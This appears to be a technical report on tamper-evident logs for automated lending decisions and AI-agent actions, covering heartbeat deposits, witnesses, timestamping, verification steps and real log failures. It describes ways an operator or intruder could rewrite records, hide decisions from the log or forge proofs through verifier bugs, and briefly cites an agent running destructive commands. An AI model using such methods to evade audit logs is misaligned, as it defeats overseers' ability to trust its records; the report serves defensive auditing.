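| 1 day | 24 hours | 12 hours | about 10,000 | 365 |

Most importantly, the exposure window should close before the lender learns which record it would like to change. With a daily heartbeat at midnight, if the applicant who received refusal 6,204 at 14:53 complained at 16:00, the lender would have eight hours to rewrite it. Under the ten-minute schedule, the record was fixed at 15:00:02. If the lender withholds each decision until the holder has acknowledged it, the applicant must wait for the window to close, which takes about five minutes on average with ten-minute heartbeats and half a minute with one-minute heartbeats.

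The formulas assume that every heartbeat arrives. If *m* heartbeats in a row fail, the longest window grows to (*m* + 1)*T* + *d*. In *CATP*, which describes a recorder for coding agents, Zhou (2026) likewise notes that a configured interval limits the exposure only if publication, outside storage and later checks all succeed. Zhou tested this on a log of 600 entries, with outside summaries taken at entries 200 and 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries was detectable from the summary at 400, but cutting it to 550 was not, because no outsider had a summary of anything after entry 400. The log's own check passed after both cuts.

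### Slow confirmations and urgent records

Shortening *T* does little if *d* is long. According to *snaproot* (2026), a service called OpenTimestamps combines many hashes into one transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain, which takes about an hour to confirm. With ten-minute heartbeats and a one-hour delay, up to 486 of the lender's records are open at once. Sending ten times as many heartbeats would reduce that only to 424.

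Other blockchains are faster. The *snaproot* system received confirmations in under five seconds on a Solana test network. *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026) gives about two seconds for a transaction to enter a block on a layer-2 network, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. These figures may understate *d*, because Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, counts a deposit only once anyone can verify its inclusion and, on systems with finality, the network will no longer reverse it.

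An operator can also make an extra deposit whenever something important happens. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a deposit after every privileged action in high-risk uses and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. Brömme likewise would batch routine messages but deposit approvals, privilege changes and data transfers immediately. Immediate deposits reduce the window for those records to *d*. They would have suited Replit's agent, especially if the deposit had to arrive before a destructive command could run. They are less useful to the lender, whose decisions are all of one kind. A selective rule would also let the lender choose which of its decisions count as important.

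### What recording costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of a complete system with a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. They compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. The first wrote plain text records. The second used the structured fields of Agent Flight Recorder in a compact binary format. The third added a hash chain, the fourth added a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and the fifth deposited each tree's root on a public blockchain.

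The events came mostly from a generator that imitated an agent making up to 10,000 tool calls, such as database queries and file edits. The timings come from 30 runs with different random seeds, while the detection rates come from single runs:

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
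| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full system | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with a plain log, the full system adds 27.3 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. For the lender, that comes to about a quarter of a second of computing and 2.4 megabytes of storage a day. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues report the addition as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those are the full system's totals.

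The median does not reflect the occasional delay when a batch closes. At every hundredth event, the prototype has to build a tree and sign a blockchain transaction, and the slowest 1 per cent of events took 30 milliseconds or more. This excludes sending the transaction, which a production system would do in the background.

Most of the extra storage comes from the structured fields, which also make the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search on the structured field returned only that one. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and acknowledge that the result partly reflects the search software.

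Waiting for a record to reach the disk can take far longer than hashing it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that approves or refuses agents' actions and stores each decision in a database before answering. At low load, storing the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, the service could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second on a single customer's chain while answering 99 per cent of requests within half a second. Zhou's recorder, which also waits for the disk, added about 85 milliseconds to each agent action, including the time to load and apply the access rules.

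Skipping the wait for records to reach the disk is risky. When Shaw set the database to confirm records before they were on disk, crashes in five runs erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every remaining chain still passed its check. The lender does not need to take this risk, because Shaw's laptop could handle about 500 times the lender's volume.

Preparing a heartbeat can become slow if the software processes the whole chain each time. Zhou's tool does this, and it took about 0.37 seconds for 10,000 entries, rising by 20.3 microseconds per entry. If that rate continued, a heartbeat over the 900,000 records the lender has after 90 days would take 18 seconds. The lender can avoid this by saving the intermediate hashes of its Merkle tree, so that each heartbeat needs fewer than 200 new hashes.

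### Why the chain missed the last record and every fork

The hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed them at the final event because no later record held that event's hash. The Merkle layer detected changes to this event because the prototype had already put its original hash into a finished tree. With 10,000 events in batches of 100, the last event happened to complete a batch. The final records of an unfinished batch would not have had this protection.

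The rates for the chain and the trees are also high because the simulated edits evidently left the later hashes unchanged. The lender would recompute those hashes. Only the last row of the table is relevant to detecting the lender's edits, because only that configuration puts a root where the operator cannot change it.

The fork tests show this most clearly. A fork is a second history that shares its beginning with the first, as in a split view. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded one branch and deposited its roots, then used a separate recorder for another branch. Each branch was internally valid, so neither the chain nor the trees could expose the fork. Comparing the second branch with the deposited roots exposed it at all ten positions. Comparing it with a copy of the same roots held in escrow would have given the same result, so the test shows the value of an outside copy, not of a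 blockchain in particular.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare blockchain deposits with signed summaries or timestamps, and they leave that to future work. They also note that an operator may deliberately delay its deposits, which only an outside observer of the schedule would notice, and their prototype has no such observer.

### Blockchain fees

To estimate fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 deposits on a test version of Base, a layer-2 network. They multiplied the computation used by assumed prices for Ethereum and for a layer-2 network, with one unit of Ethereum's currency at $2,500. This gives $6.885 per deposit on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on layer 2. For 100,000 events at one a second, the costs were:

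| Events per deposit | Time between deposits | Deposits | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 s | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1 min 40 s | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 min 20 s | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 min 40 s | 100 | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The cost depends on the number of deposits, not on how many events each one covers. At the same prices, the lender's ten-minute heartbeats would cost about $362,000 a year on Ethereum or $121 on layer 2. One-minute heartbeats on layer 2 would cost about $1,200 a year, and daily ones 84 cents. These figures are rough because fees rise and fall with demand.

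The prototype makes a deposit after a fixed number of events, but a decision log should make deposits at fixed time intervals. At the lender's rate, a batch of 100 decisions takes 14.4 minutes. If applications stopped halfway through a batch, the last 50 decisions would stay open to changes until applications resumed.

### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority signs a statement that a certain hash existed at a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out the standard procedure. The lender would send the hash of heartbeat 90, and the authority would add the time and a serial number, sign the result and return it as a token. The IETF's *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

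The authority may check only the type and length of the hash and must not name the customer in the token. This protects privacy, but it also means the authority cannot tell which log a hash belongs to, so it cannot notice a missing heartbeat or object to two conflicting ones for 15:00. The lender could obtain tokens for both and later destroy whichever was inconvenient. A timestamp is therefore useful only if someone other than the lender holds the heartbeat and its token.

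If a thief steals the authority's signing key, nobody can rely on any token signed with it, including the genuine ones. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the customer get a second token from another authority.

In the European Union, a "qualified" timestamp carries a legal presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data is intact, according to Better Regulation's *Article 41 Legal effect of electronic time stamps*. The provider must be on the EU's Trusted List, according to SK ID Solutions, a timestamping company. Disig sells 500 qualified timestamps for €39.17 before tax, or about 8 cents each, according to its *Price list for qualified electronic timestamps*. At that rate, timestamping a heartbeat every ten minutes would cost about €4,100 a year, and one pack of 500 would cover a year of daily heartbeats.

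### Public transparency logs

The lender could also enter its heartbeats in somebody else's append-only log, such as Rekor, a well-known log that the open-source project Sigstore runs for software signatures. Readers have to trust its operator or the outsiders who audit it. Sigstore aims for 99.5 per cent availability and has staff on call. If Rekor only barely met that target, it would be unavailable for about 44 hours a year, long enough to delay some 260 of the lender's heartbeats.

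Rekor's design also changes to suit software developers. Sigstore has kept version 1 as the default but also runs version 2, whose web addresses change more often. According to *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 no longer returns signed timestamps and has no search index. Users therefore need a separate timestamping authority, and an applicant could not simply search version 2 for everything the lender had entered. Rekor is useful as a free additional copy, but nobody there checks whether the lender's 15:00 heartbeat arrives.

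### Write-once cloud storage

Some cloud storage lets a customer lock a file for a fixed period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete the file, and Amazon's web console requests that override by default. In compliance mode, no user, not even the account's most powerful one, can delete or overwrite the file or shorten the period.

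The one exception to compliance mode is that the whole account can be deleted. AWS removes the content of a closed account after 90 days. If the lender owned the account, it could destroy every heartbeat by closing it. The heartbeats could also be lost without any bad intent if the lender went bankrupt and an administrator closed its accounts.

The lock also protects only a particular version of a file. The lender could upload a replacement heartbeat under the same name, and anyone who opened the file normally would get the replacement. The original would still exist, but a reader would have to request earlier versions to find it.

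The solution is for the escrow holder or the regulator to own the account and give the lender permission only to add files. Readers then have to trust the account's owner and Amazon, but not the lender. A year of ten-minute heartbeats takes about 11 megabytes, so storage costs very little. Locked storage doesn't check heartbeats or report missing ones, so it is best seen as a tool for an escrow holder.

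### Whether a blockchain removes the need for prior agreement

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a public blockchain needs no prior agreement between the parties. Both sides must accept the institution that runs a timestamping authority or a transparency log, whereas anyone who has the record and its blockchain proof can check them against public data.

Their own design requires a different agreement, on which blockchain program and account count as the lender's. The prototype deposits each root through the program, called a contract, which records the account that sent it. The lender has to publish both elsewhere so that readers know them. Otherwise, a lender with several secret logs could deposit each through a different contract. The parties must also arrange how to get the records themselves, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

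The public register of logs should therefore name the contract and the account. A blockchain then offers some protection against a split view. If the lender deposits two different roots for the same period through its registered account, everyone can see both, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

But the register could just as easily list a timestamping authority or an escrow holder. The blockchain's remaining advantage is that the applicant does not have to trust a named institution. This matters most when the parties are in different countries and neither accepts an institution from the other's country.

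EU law already narrows the choice of where to deposit logs. The eIDAS regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, presumes the integrity and origin of records in a qualified electronic archive, and the integrity and order of records in a qualified electronic ledger. These presumptions apply even if the parties never agreed on a provider. A qualified ledger must be created and managed by one or more approved providers, so a public blockchain that nobody manages would probably not qualify, though a court could not reject its records for that reason alone.

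Brömme also prefers a blockchain but accepts other kinds of outside deposit if the operator states whom readers must trust and what happens when the service is unavailable.

### A choice for the lender

For ten-minute heartbeats, the options compare as follows:

| Custodian | Whom readers must trust | Yearly cost | Availability | If the lender goes out of business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority and its key | About €4,100 | Depends on the provider | Tokens survive only if somebody else has copies |
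| Public transparency log | The log's operator or its auditors | Free | 99.5% target for Rekor | Entries last as long as the log |
| Escrow holder | The holder | By negotiation | Set by contract | Heartbeats survive if the lender has paid in advance |
| Public blockchain, layer 2 | The network | About $121 in fees | Often depends on one company that orders transactions | Roots survive, but not the records |
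| Write-once storage | The account's owner and the cloud company | Very little for storage | Depends on the cloud company | Lost after 90 days if the lender's account closes |

Of these, only an escrow holder is responsible for noticing a missed heartbeat. Each of the lender's two holders should store the heartbeats under a compliance lock in its own account. In the EU, one holder should be a qualified archive, which is supervised by a national authority and can issue signed reports that the data is intact. An archive has no general duty to expect a deposit every ten minutes, so the contract has to add that duty.

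The lender should also buy a qualified timestamp for the last heartbeat of each day and send the token to both holders and the regulator. Because the heartbeats form a chain, that token also covers all the earlier ones. If both holders agreed months later to help the lender replace heartbeat 90, they would need a new token with the old date, which an honest authority would not issue. The collusion would have to begin before the end of the day of the decision. The timestamps cost about €39 a year, on top of the holders' fees.

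Ten minutes is a reasonable interval if applicants can wait a few minutes for an answer. A lender that promises near-instant decisions should send a heartbeat every minute. Each heartbeat is 216 bytes, so the holders could easily handle that rate. A lender with many customers outside the EU might add a daily blockchain deposit. The fees would be less than a dollar a year, but maintaining the account, its keys and the contract would cost far more. A lender whose disputes all go before EU courts has little reason to pay for this.

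## Checking a log after a dispute

Seventy days after the refusal, the applicant complains and says they entered an income of 42,000. The lender hands over a log in which record 6,204 shows 24,000. The lender has recomputed every later hash and signed everything again, so the file is internally consistent. Meanwhile, it has kept sending heartbeats computed from the original hashes, because the witnesses would have refused anything else. At the end of day 90, the regulator checks the file, which now holds 900,000 records.

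### The order of the checks

Whoever checks the log, here the regulator, is the verifier. The verifier should:

1. Take the lender's public key from the register of logs, the witnesses' keys from the policy that names them, and the escrow holders' keys from the contract. Accept no key that arrives with the log.
2. Collect the heartbeats and acknowledgements from both holders, and the cosignatures from wherever the witnesses publish them.
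3. Ask the lender for the log, keep an untouched copy, and reject any record that two programs could read differently.
4. Recompute the hash chain from the first record to the last, comparing every link and verifying every signature.
5. Compute the Merkle root at the record count given in each heartbeat, and compare it with the root in that heartbeat.
6. Confirm that the log only grew. The record count must never fall from one heartbeat to the next, and the cosignatures must agree with the heartbeats.
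7. List every missed or late heartbeat and the decisions it left open to changes for longer.
8. Open the payload of record 6,204 and compare its hash with the one in the record's header.

The lender's altered file passes the first four steps. It passes step 5 for heartbeats 0 to 89 but fails for heartbeat 90, whose root covers the original record, and for every later heartbeat. It passes step 8 because the lender also recomputed the payload's hash. A verifier who started by opening the disputed record would have found matching hashes and might have stopped there.

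The verifier checks the keys first because every signature check depends on them. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), a draft format for records of AI agents' actions, puts a fingerprint of the signing key inside each record. The verifier must compare this fingerprint with the key it has found before checking any signature. Otherwise, someone who replaced the published key could re-sign a record and pass the signature check. The lender could still replace both the key and the fingerprint, so the verifier needs a copy of the key that someone other than the lender has held since before the dispute.

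Collecting the outside copies before asking for the log forces the lender to commit to one version without knowing which copies survive.

Step 3 guards against records that can be read in two ways. Msebenzi requires verifiers to reject any record that repeats a field name. If record 6,204 contained both `"income":42000` and `"income":24000`, one program might show the first figure and another the second, even though the bytes and the hash were the same.

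Only step 8 needs anyone's personal data, so the regulator can check 900,000 records and read a single application.

If step 5 succeeds for every heartbeat, one file contains every earlier version of the log, which shows that the log only grew. A reader who doesn't have the whole log needs separate consistency proofs to check this.

Msebenzi specifies that verifiers should stop at the first failure. That suits software that needs a quick yes or no, but in a dispute it is better to finish all eight steps, because the later results help locate the change.

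### Which record changed, and when

In the lender's log, 90 heartbeats match and the following 12,871 fail. Pavlou and Snodgrass explain in *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* that a single switch from success to failure is typical, because each outside hash covers everything before it, so once one fails, all the later ones fail too. In a worked example, a database deposits a hash every two days and an outsider rechecks the stored data every six. On day 22, someone alters data from day 16. The analysis can narrow the altered data only to a two-day deposit interval, days 15 and 16, and the time of the alteration only to a six-day checking interval, between days 18 and 24.

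The lender's first altered record is therefore one of the 69 that entered the log between heartbeats 89 and 90.

If the holders kept the consistency proof that came with heartbeat 90, the regulator can narrow this further. The proof has ten hashes, each covering a separate block of the 6,250 records. The regulator recomputes all ten from the lender's file. The first eight match, but the ninth, for records 6,193 to 6,208, does not, which leaves 16 candidates. The tenth also fails, but the regulator can learn little from that about the records it covers, because their headers contain chain hashes that the lender had to recompute.

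The regulator can see exactly what changed by decrypting the copy of the original records that the lender deposited that night and comparing it with the lender's file, record by record. The comparison shows both the old income and the new one.

If no copy was deposited, the regulator can still test the applicant's claim by changing the income in the lender's version of the application back to 42,000, rebuilding record 6,204, and recomputing the 47 chain hashes from there to record 6,250. If the resulting root matches heartbeat 90, the original record contained 42,000. If the remaining 12,870 heartbeats also match, nothing else in the log changed. A mismatch would prove much less, because the lender might also have changed another field.

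Dating the edit is harder. The lender must have made it after 15:00:02 on the day of the decision, when the holder received heartbeat 90, and before it handed over the file. The heartbeats in between do not narrow that period, because the lender computed them from the original hashes. Only rereading the stored records can do so. If the regulator had rehashed the whole log on days 30 and 60 and found no mismatch, the edit would seem to date from after day 60.

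This works well against an insider or intruder who alters the only copy. But the lender itself could keep an untouched log to show at inspections and prepare the altered one whenever it liked, so the check on day 60 shows only which version the lender chose to produce. Pavlou and Snodgrass also point out that checking more often than depositing gains nothing, because a verifier can test only what someone has already deposited.

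### Four verdicts

The Agent Record draft, by Maintainer, requires checking software to end with one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Conditions | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | Every proof verifies, and an independent witness, whose key the verifier obtained separately, signed this checkpoint as a continuation of an earlier one | If the witness is honest, nobody changed the records it had already covered |
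| Consistent but unwitnessed | Every proof verifies with an operator's key obtained separately, but no such witness signature is available | The operator signed this log, but may have rewritten it yesterday |
| Unanchored | Every proof verifies, but every key came with the evidence | The parts of the file fit together, and anyone could have made it |
| Diverged | A proof fails, a key differs from the one obtained separately, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witnessed checkpoint conflicts with it | Nobody should rely on this version until someone explains the failure |

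The lender's altered log can receive three of these verdicts. A verifier who uses the keys in the file will call it "unanchored". One who takes the lender's key from the register but consults no witness will call it "consistent but unwitnessed". The verdict becomes "diverged" only when the verifier checks the log against the witnesses' checkpoint from 15:00. Any report of a verdict should therefore list the keys and outside evidence that the verifier used, and where each came from.

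The verdict "witnessed" also requires only one witness's signature. The lender's readers expect signatures from five of the seven witnesses, so their software should require five before it gives this verdict.

The draft has no verdict for a check that the verifier could not complete. The verifier built by Bindschaedler and colleagues can return "incomplete". Msebenzi separates INVALID (a record failed against a known key) from UNVERIFIABLE (the verifier could not establish an answer) so that a reader can tell a rewritten record from an unreachable key.

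But the draft's order of checks undermines this. Before verifying the signature, the software compares the recorded action with a separate hash of the request, and it returns UNVERIFIABLE if they don't match. So if a database administrator without the signing key changed the input data for decision 6,204, the result would be the same as if the key server were down. Msebenzi allows software to report a more detailed result alongside the verdict, and the lender's verifier should always identify the check that failed.

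### Faults in the checking software

Outside reviewers and the project's own audit found serious faults in the Agent Record's reference verifier. Maintainer reports that the project ran the code to demonstrate each fault before fixing it.

The first mistake was that the software checked some signatures against keys supplied with the evidence, so a forger could supply both the signature and the key. Two reviewers, one reading the code and the other running it, each found a different case within a day. The project then looked for the same mistake elsewhere and found it in the check of the signature over the whole exported record, when the software was run the default way given in its documentation.

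A signature check is only as trustworthy as the source of the key. Developers can test the verifier by forging a complete log with a new key and confirming that the verifier does not accept it as authentic. The project's experience also suggests that after fixing one such fault, developers should look for every other place where the software takes a key, a count or a time from the file it is checking.

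The second fault affected very large logs. To follow a proof up the tree, the verifier repeatedly halves the position and size of the log. The reference software did this with a shift operation, which in some programming languages keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a number. A log size just above 4,294,967,296 therefore became zero after one halving. The halving loop then ended before the step that ties the old root to the new tree, but the final check still passed. Anyone could forge inclusion and consistency proofs with almost no effort.

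The lender can trigger this fault without logging that many records, because the verifier reads the size from the checkpoint and the lender can sign a checkpoint with any size written in it. At 10,000 decisions a day, an honest log would take almost 1,200 years to get that large. Because a forger chooses the data, the verifier should validate every number before using it, even where honest data would never reach the limit. It should treat a checkpoint for four billion records as suspect when the latest heartbeat covers 900,000.

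The third fault was inconsistent handling of malformed hashes. If a hash contains an invalid character, some decoding software drops the rest of the hash, while other software replaces the bad part with a zero. Two verifiers could then reach opposite results on the same proof, and each party to the dispute could cite the result it preferred. Maintainer now requires a hash to be exactly 64 lowercase hexadecimal characters. Verifiers should reject malformed input before calculating anything from it.

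Software doesn't always follow strict written rules. Msebenzi requires software to reject numbers too large for the standard number format, but reports that the reference software still accepts some of them. Msebenzi's six published test cases also leave a gap. They include a chain of several records, meant to catch verifiers that check signatures without checking links. However, the chain is intact, so a verifier that ignored the links would still return the correct verdict, VALID. A chain with a broken link would be a better test because such a verifier would wrongly accept it.

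The Agent Record project will not consider its first specification complete until two independent developers have built verifiers from the text and obtained the same verdicts. As of August 2026, nobody had built such a verifier.

### Symptoms and their causes

Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded no false alarms in their tests. But they used freshly generated logs, and acknowledge that formatting problems, key management failures and delayed deposits could cause trouble in practice. Real logs go through software upgrades, database moves and hardware faults, any of which can look like tampering:

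| Symptom | Innocent causes | Guilty causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken link, or a root that does not match | Change of record format, flipped bit, faulty database move | Someone edited, deleted or reordered records | Whether one record fails or all those from before an upgrade |
| A missing heartbeat | Network fault, holder's outage, crashed recorder | The operator wanted time to edit recent records | Whether the other holder received it |
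| A shorter log | Server that lags behind, restored backup, lost database | Someone deleted records from the end | The record count in the latest heartbeat |
| Two valid roots for one record count | Faulty recovery after an outage, stolen key | Split view | The first record at which the two versions differ |
| A clock that jumps | Clock correction, batch processing, faulty database move | Someone backdated or reordered records | The heartbeats before and after the record |

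The documentation of *waxseal*, an open-source library for AI agents' logs, describes a case of the first kind. The developers of an unnamed live system added fields to the data that went into each hash without giving the new format its own label. The checking software applied the new rule to old records, and all of them failed. In another case, in August 2026, a release of beads, a memory tool for agents, mistakenly included a change to its database format. When users went back to the earlier version, the database would not open, and the only workaround disabled the safety check entirely.

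A format mistake causes a different pattern of failures than an edit does. If the verifier applies the wrong format to the lender's oldest records, even the earliest non-empty heartbeats fail, whereas after the edit to record 6,204, the first 90 still passed.

The *waxseal* library labels each record with a fingerprint of its format. If the format is unknown, it reports the record as "unverifiable" rather than as tampered with, which avoids false accusations. But someone could alter a record and give it an invented format label, and the software would apparently report it as unverifiable instead of reporting a broken hash. The lender should therefore register each format before using it, and a disputed record in an unregistered format should count as unproven.

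A log can look shorter, or disappear, without its operator deleting anything. McGee (2024), in *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024*, reported that a Certificate Transparency log returned different checkpoints when asked for its latest one, though not different roots for the same size. This may have happened because some of its servers lagged behind others. In September 2022 DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, lost the database of its Yeti logs while preparing to move them to larger machines. DigiCert stopped accepting entries and recommended dropping the log, as Rowley (2022) told the system's other users in *Yeti CT log database issue*.

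Even two conflicting roots can have an innocent cause. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), a mailing-list discussion of conflicting checkpoints from the security company Venafi, Steve Topletz replied for the company that its database had become inconsistent during recovery from an Amazon storage outage and that no certificate data was lost. The lender could offer the same excuse for a split view, so the regulator should ask for both complete versions. A fault during recovery would probably affect records from around the outage. Two versions that differ only in whether refusals had a human review would be much harder to explain.

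### The clock that jumped by two weeks

A failed database move can also change the times in a log. *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022) describes an incident at Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates. In December 2021 it split the database behind its certificate logs into several parts, and some rows went missing. When certificates from those rows arrived a second time, the software did not recognise them and created new rows with new times. The log then served the new times for the old entries as well. One entry from 24 November appeared with a time on 9 December.

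Let's Encrypt's own monitoring tool had submitted most or all of the duplicates as part of a routine test, and it raised no alarm when the log accepted them. Other monitors missed the problem too, and more than three months passed before someone reported it on the mailing list. Gable believes that most monitors only check new entries against the last checkpoint and never reread old ones. An operator could exploit this by logging a certificate correctly, waiting for the monitors to check it, and then serving altered data to everyone else.

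The lender did the same with record 6,204. The heartbeats and witnesses' signatures were in order, and only step 5, which recomputes the roots from the records, exposed the change. A regulator that supervises such logs should therefore reread them from the beginning now and then.

Let's Encrypt searched for damage and found 3,483 entries whose times were out of order, of which 370 proved corrupt when compared with an independent copy kept by Google. The others needed no repair. A similar scan of another log had found entries a second or two out of order only because the software processed them in batches. Msebenzi therefore lets verifiers tolerate small backward steps in time, but warns that records could be reordered within that margin without detection from their times. For the lender, the heartbeats before and after a record are a better test than the record's own clock.

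### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

DigiCert had lost another log, Yeti 2022, a year before the database failure. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, describes the earlier loss in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021). On 30 June 2021 the monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066.

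DigiCert said that this entry had "shifted one bit" before DigiCert signed the checkpoint. Ayer tested the explanation by computing the correct hash of the entry and flipping each of its 256 bits in turn. The hash with the lowest bit of the first byte flipped was in the log's tree and led to the signed root. This is strong evidence for DigiCert's account, because replacing the certificate would have changed about half the bits of the hash. The signed root included the flipped hash, so the error must have occurred before the signature.

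Nobody established what flipped the bit. Ayer thought a hardware fault or a cosmic ray was likely. O'Brien (2021), writing for Google Chrome in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, said there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

DigiCert could not repair the log because it could not find a certificate that produced the flipped hash, and signing a second root for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like a split view. The log became read-only and Chrome stopped treating it as current. Website visitors noticed nothing, because browsers already required each certificate to have receipts from more than one log.

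Two escrow holders would not give the lender the same protection, because both would receive the same faulty root. The lender can avoid most such errors by recomputing the hashes of the new records, about 69 per heartbeat, from the stored bytes before it signs. If a bit in a stored payload flips later, the verifier can try flipping each bit back in turn. This takes at most 8,000 attempts for a 1,000-byte payload, and a match with the logged hash clears the lender and restores the record.

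How often such failures are innocent depends on who runs the log. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists 23 failures up to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Twelve came from two kinds of software design mistake, two from cosmic rays and one from a security compromise. Four had no known cause. The list includes no deliberate alteration by an operator. But these operators had little to gain from changing old entries, and they knew outsiders were watching. A lender facing a complaint has a motive to change entries, so the regulator should not assume that its log failures are innocent as often.

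### Responding to a failed check

The regulator should first preserve the file as the lender delivered it, the heartbeats, the cosignatures, and the version and output of the checking software. It should also deposit a hash of the lender's file with an outside holder, so that the lender cannot later credibly accuse the regulator of altering the evidence.

The next step is to repeat the check with a fresh copy of the file and a second verifier that somebody else wrote. If the two results differ, the fault may be in the software. If they match, the regulator should test for innocent causes that leave a recognisable pattern, such as a changed format or a single flipped bit, and then ask the lender to explain the failure in writing, with dates to compare with the heartbeats. Let's Encrypt's report on its corrupted times is a good model because it gave a timeline, the cause, the commands its staff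 had run and a full list of the affected entries.

Until someone explains the failure, record 6,204 is unproven, and the lender should not be able to rely on it. Other records may still be usable, because everything up to heartbeat 89 matches and the regulator can prove later records once it has the original of 6,204.

The lender must never repair the log silently, even if it is innocent. Suppose a disk fault changes one bit of record 6,204, and a technician notices on day 40, retypes the damaged field and tells no one. If the new text differs from the original by even one space, the record still fails the check against heartbeat 90. The lender has also destroyed the damaged bytes, which were its best evidence of a disk fault, and an outsider cannot tell the repair from a fraudulent edit.

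An operator may openly repair a log by restoring data to match a root it has already signed, but may not change the root to match the data. Let's Encrypt made such a repair when it copied the original entries back from Google's mirror, and it published the tool it had used. When diagnosing Yeti 2022, Andrew Ayer mentioned that the operator of another log, Nimbus 2018, had also corrected the entries it served so that they matched its signed checkpoint again. In Yeti 2022, the signed root itself covered the error, so there was nothing to restore.

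The lender should keep the damaged bytes, restore the original from the deposited copy, and append a record to the log describing the fault, the repair and who made it. The next heartbeat then dates that record. If the error is under a signed root, the lender should publish the faulty hash, close the log and start a new one linked to it. A verifier who inserts the published hash in the right place can still confirm every other record in the old log.

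## Dealing with records that are missing or false from the start

Hashes, witnesses and heartbeats protect a record only after an outsider holds a commitment to it. A regulator who suspects that a decision was left out, or that its record was false from the start, needs evidence from outside the log, such as the applicant's letter, the bank's payment records or a fresh run of the model.

### Three failures that pass every check

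At 14:53:18, four seconds after the refusal in decision 6,204, the lender refuses another applicant. An employee has run this application through a copy of the model that has no recorder, and sends the refusal letter manually. This creates no record, so the next ordinary decision becomes record 6,205. By 15:00 the lender has made 6,251 decisions, but its heartbeat covers 6,250 records.

Suppose the model refused decision 6,204 mainly because of the applicant's postcode, which the lender has promised not to use. The lender's software writes "income too low" in the record, and the 15:00 heartbeat fixes those words permanently. Msebenzi admits that a reader of operator-signed records can detect changes made after signing, but not dishonesty at the time of signing.

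Just after the 16:00 heartbeat, an intruder takes over the recorder's machine. The model gives several of the intruder's accomplices a score of 480, but the intruder approves their loans and records scores of 720. The lender's hardware module signs whatever the machine sends it, so every record from then on has the right format, the right record number and a valid signature, but may be false.

The regulator's eight steps for checking a log would succeed in all of these cases.

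### Why the log cannot reveal an unrecorded decision

Suppose one lender makes 6,250 decisions by 15:00 and records them all. Another makes the same 6,250, plus one that it keeps out of the log. The two logs can be identical byte for byte, with the same sequence numbers, hash chain and Merkle root. Checking software that has only the log and its heartbeats must then give both lenders the same verdict.

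Sequence numbers count records, not decisions. An inclusion proof needs a record to start from, and a consistency proof compares two states of the log. Neither uses the number of decisions the lender actually made. What a check can find depends on when the lender drops the decision:

| When the lender drops a decision | Gap in the sequence numbers | Merkle proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Before it reaches the recorder | No | Pass |
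| After the recorder receives it, but before numbering | No | Pass |
| After numbering, but before an outsider holds a commitment | Not if the lender renumbers the later records | Pass |
| After a heartbeat covers it | Not if the lender renumbers the later records | Fail |

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that, under an explicit model, nobody can establish a claim such as "every external action is logged" without a record that the agent does not write.

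### Two drafts that claim completeness

Kamimura proposes Merkle proofs to deal with missing records. According to the VAP draft, inclusion and consistency proofs let auditors detect selective omission and prove that they have received every record. This is true for records that entered the log before an outside commitment, but not for the employee's secret refusal, so the draft's claim of "provably complete audit trails" is too strong.

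UUID v7 identifiers, which the draft also suggests for finding gaps, do not show when a record is missing. They combine a timestamp with random bits, so they sort by time but are not consecutive.

Kamimura cites Certificate Transparency as evidence that Merkle trees can provide completeness. But a certificate that nobody submits is absent from every tree. Website owners get their certificates logged because browsers reject those without timestamps from the logs. Completeness there depends on whether those who rely on certificates refuse unlogged ones. The lender could use the same approach.

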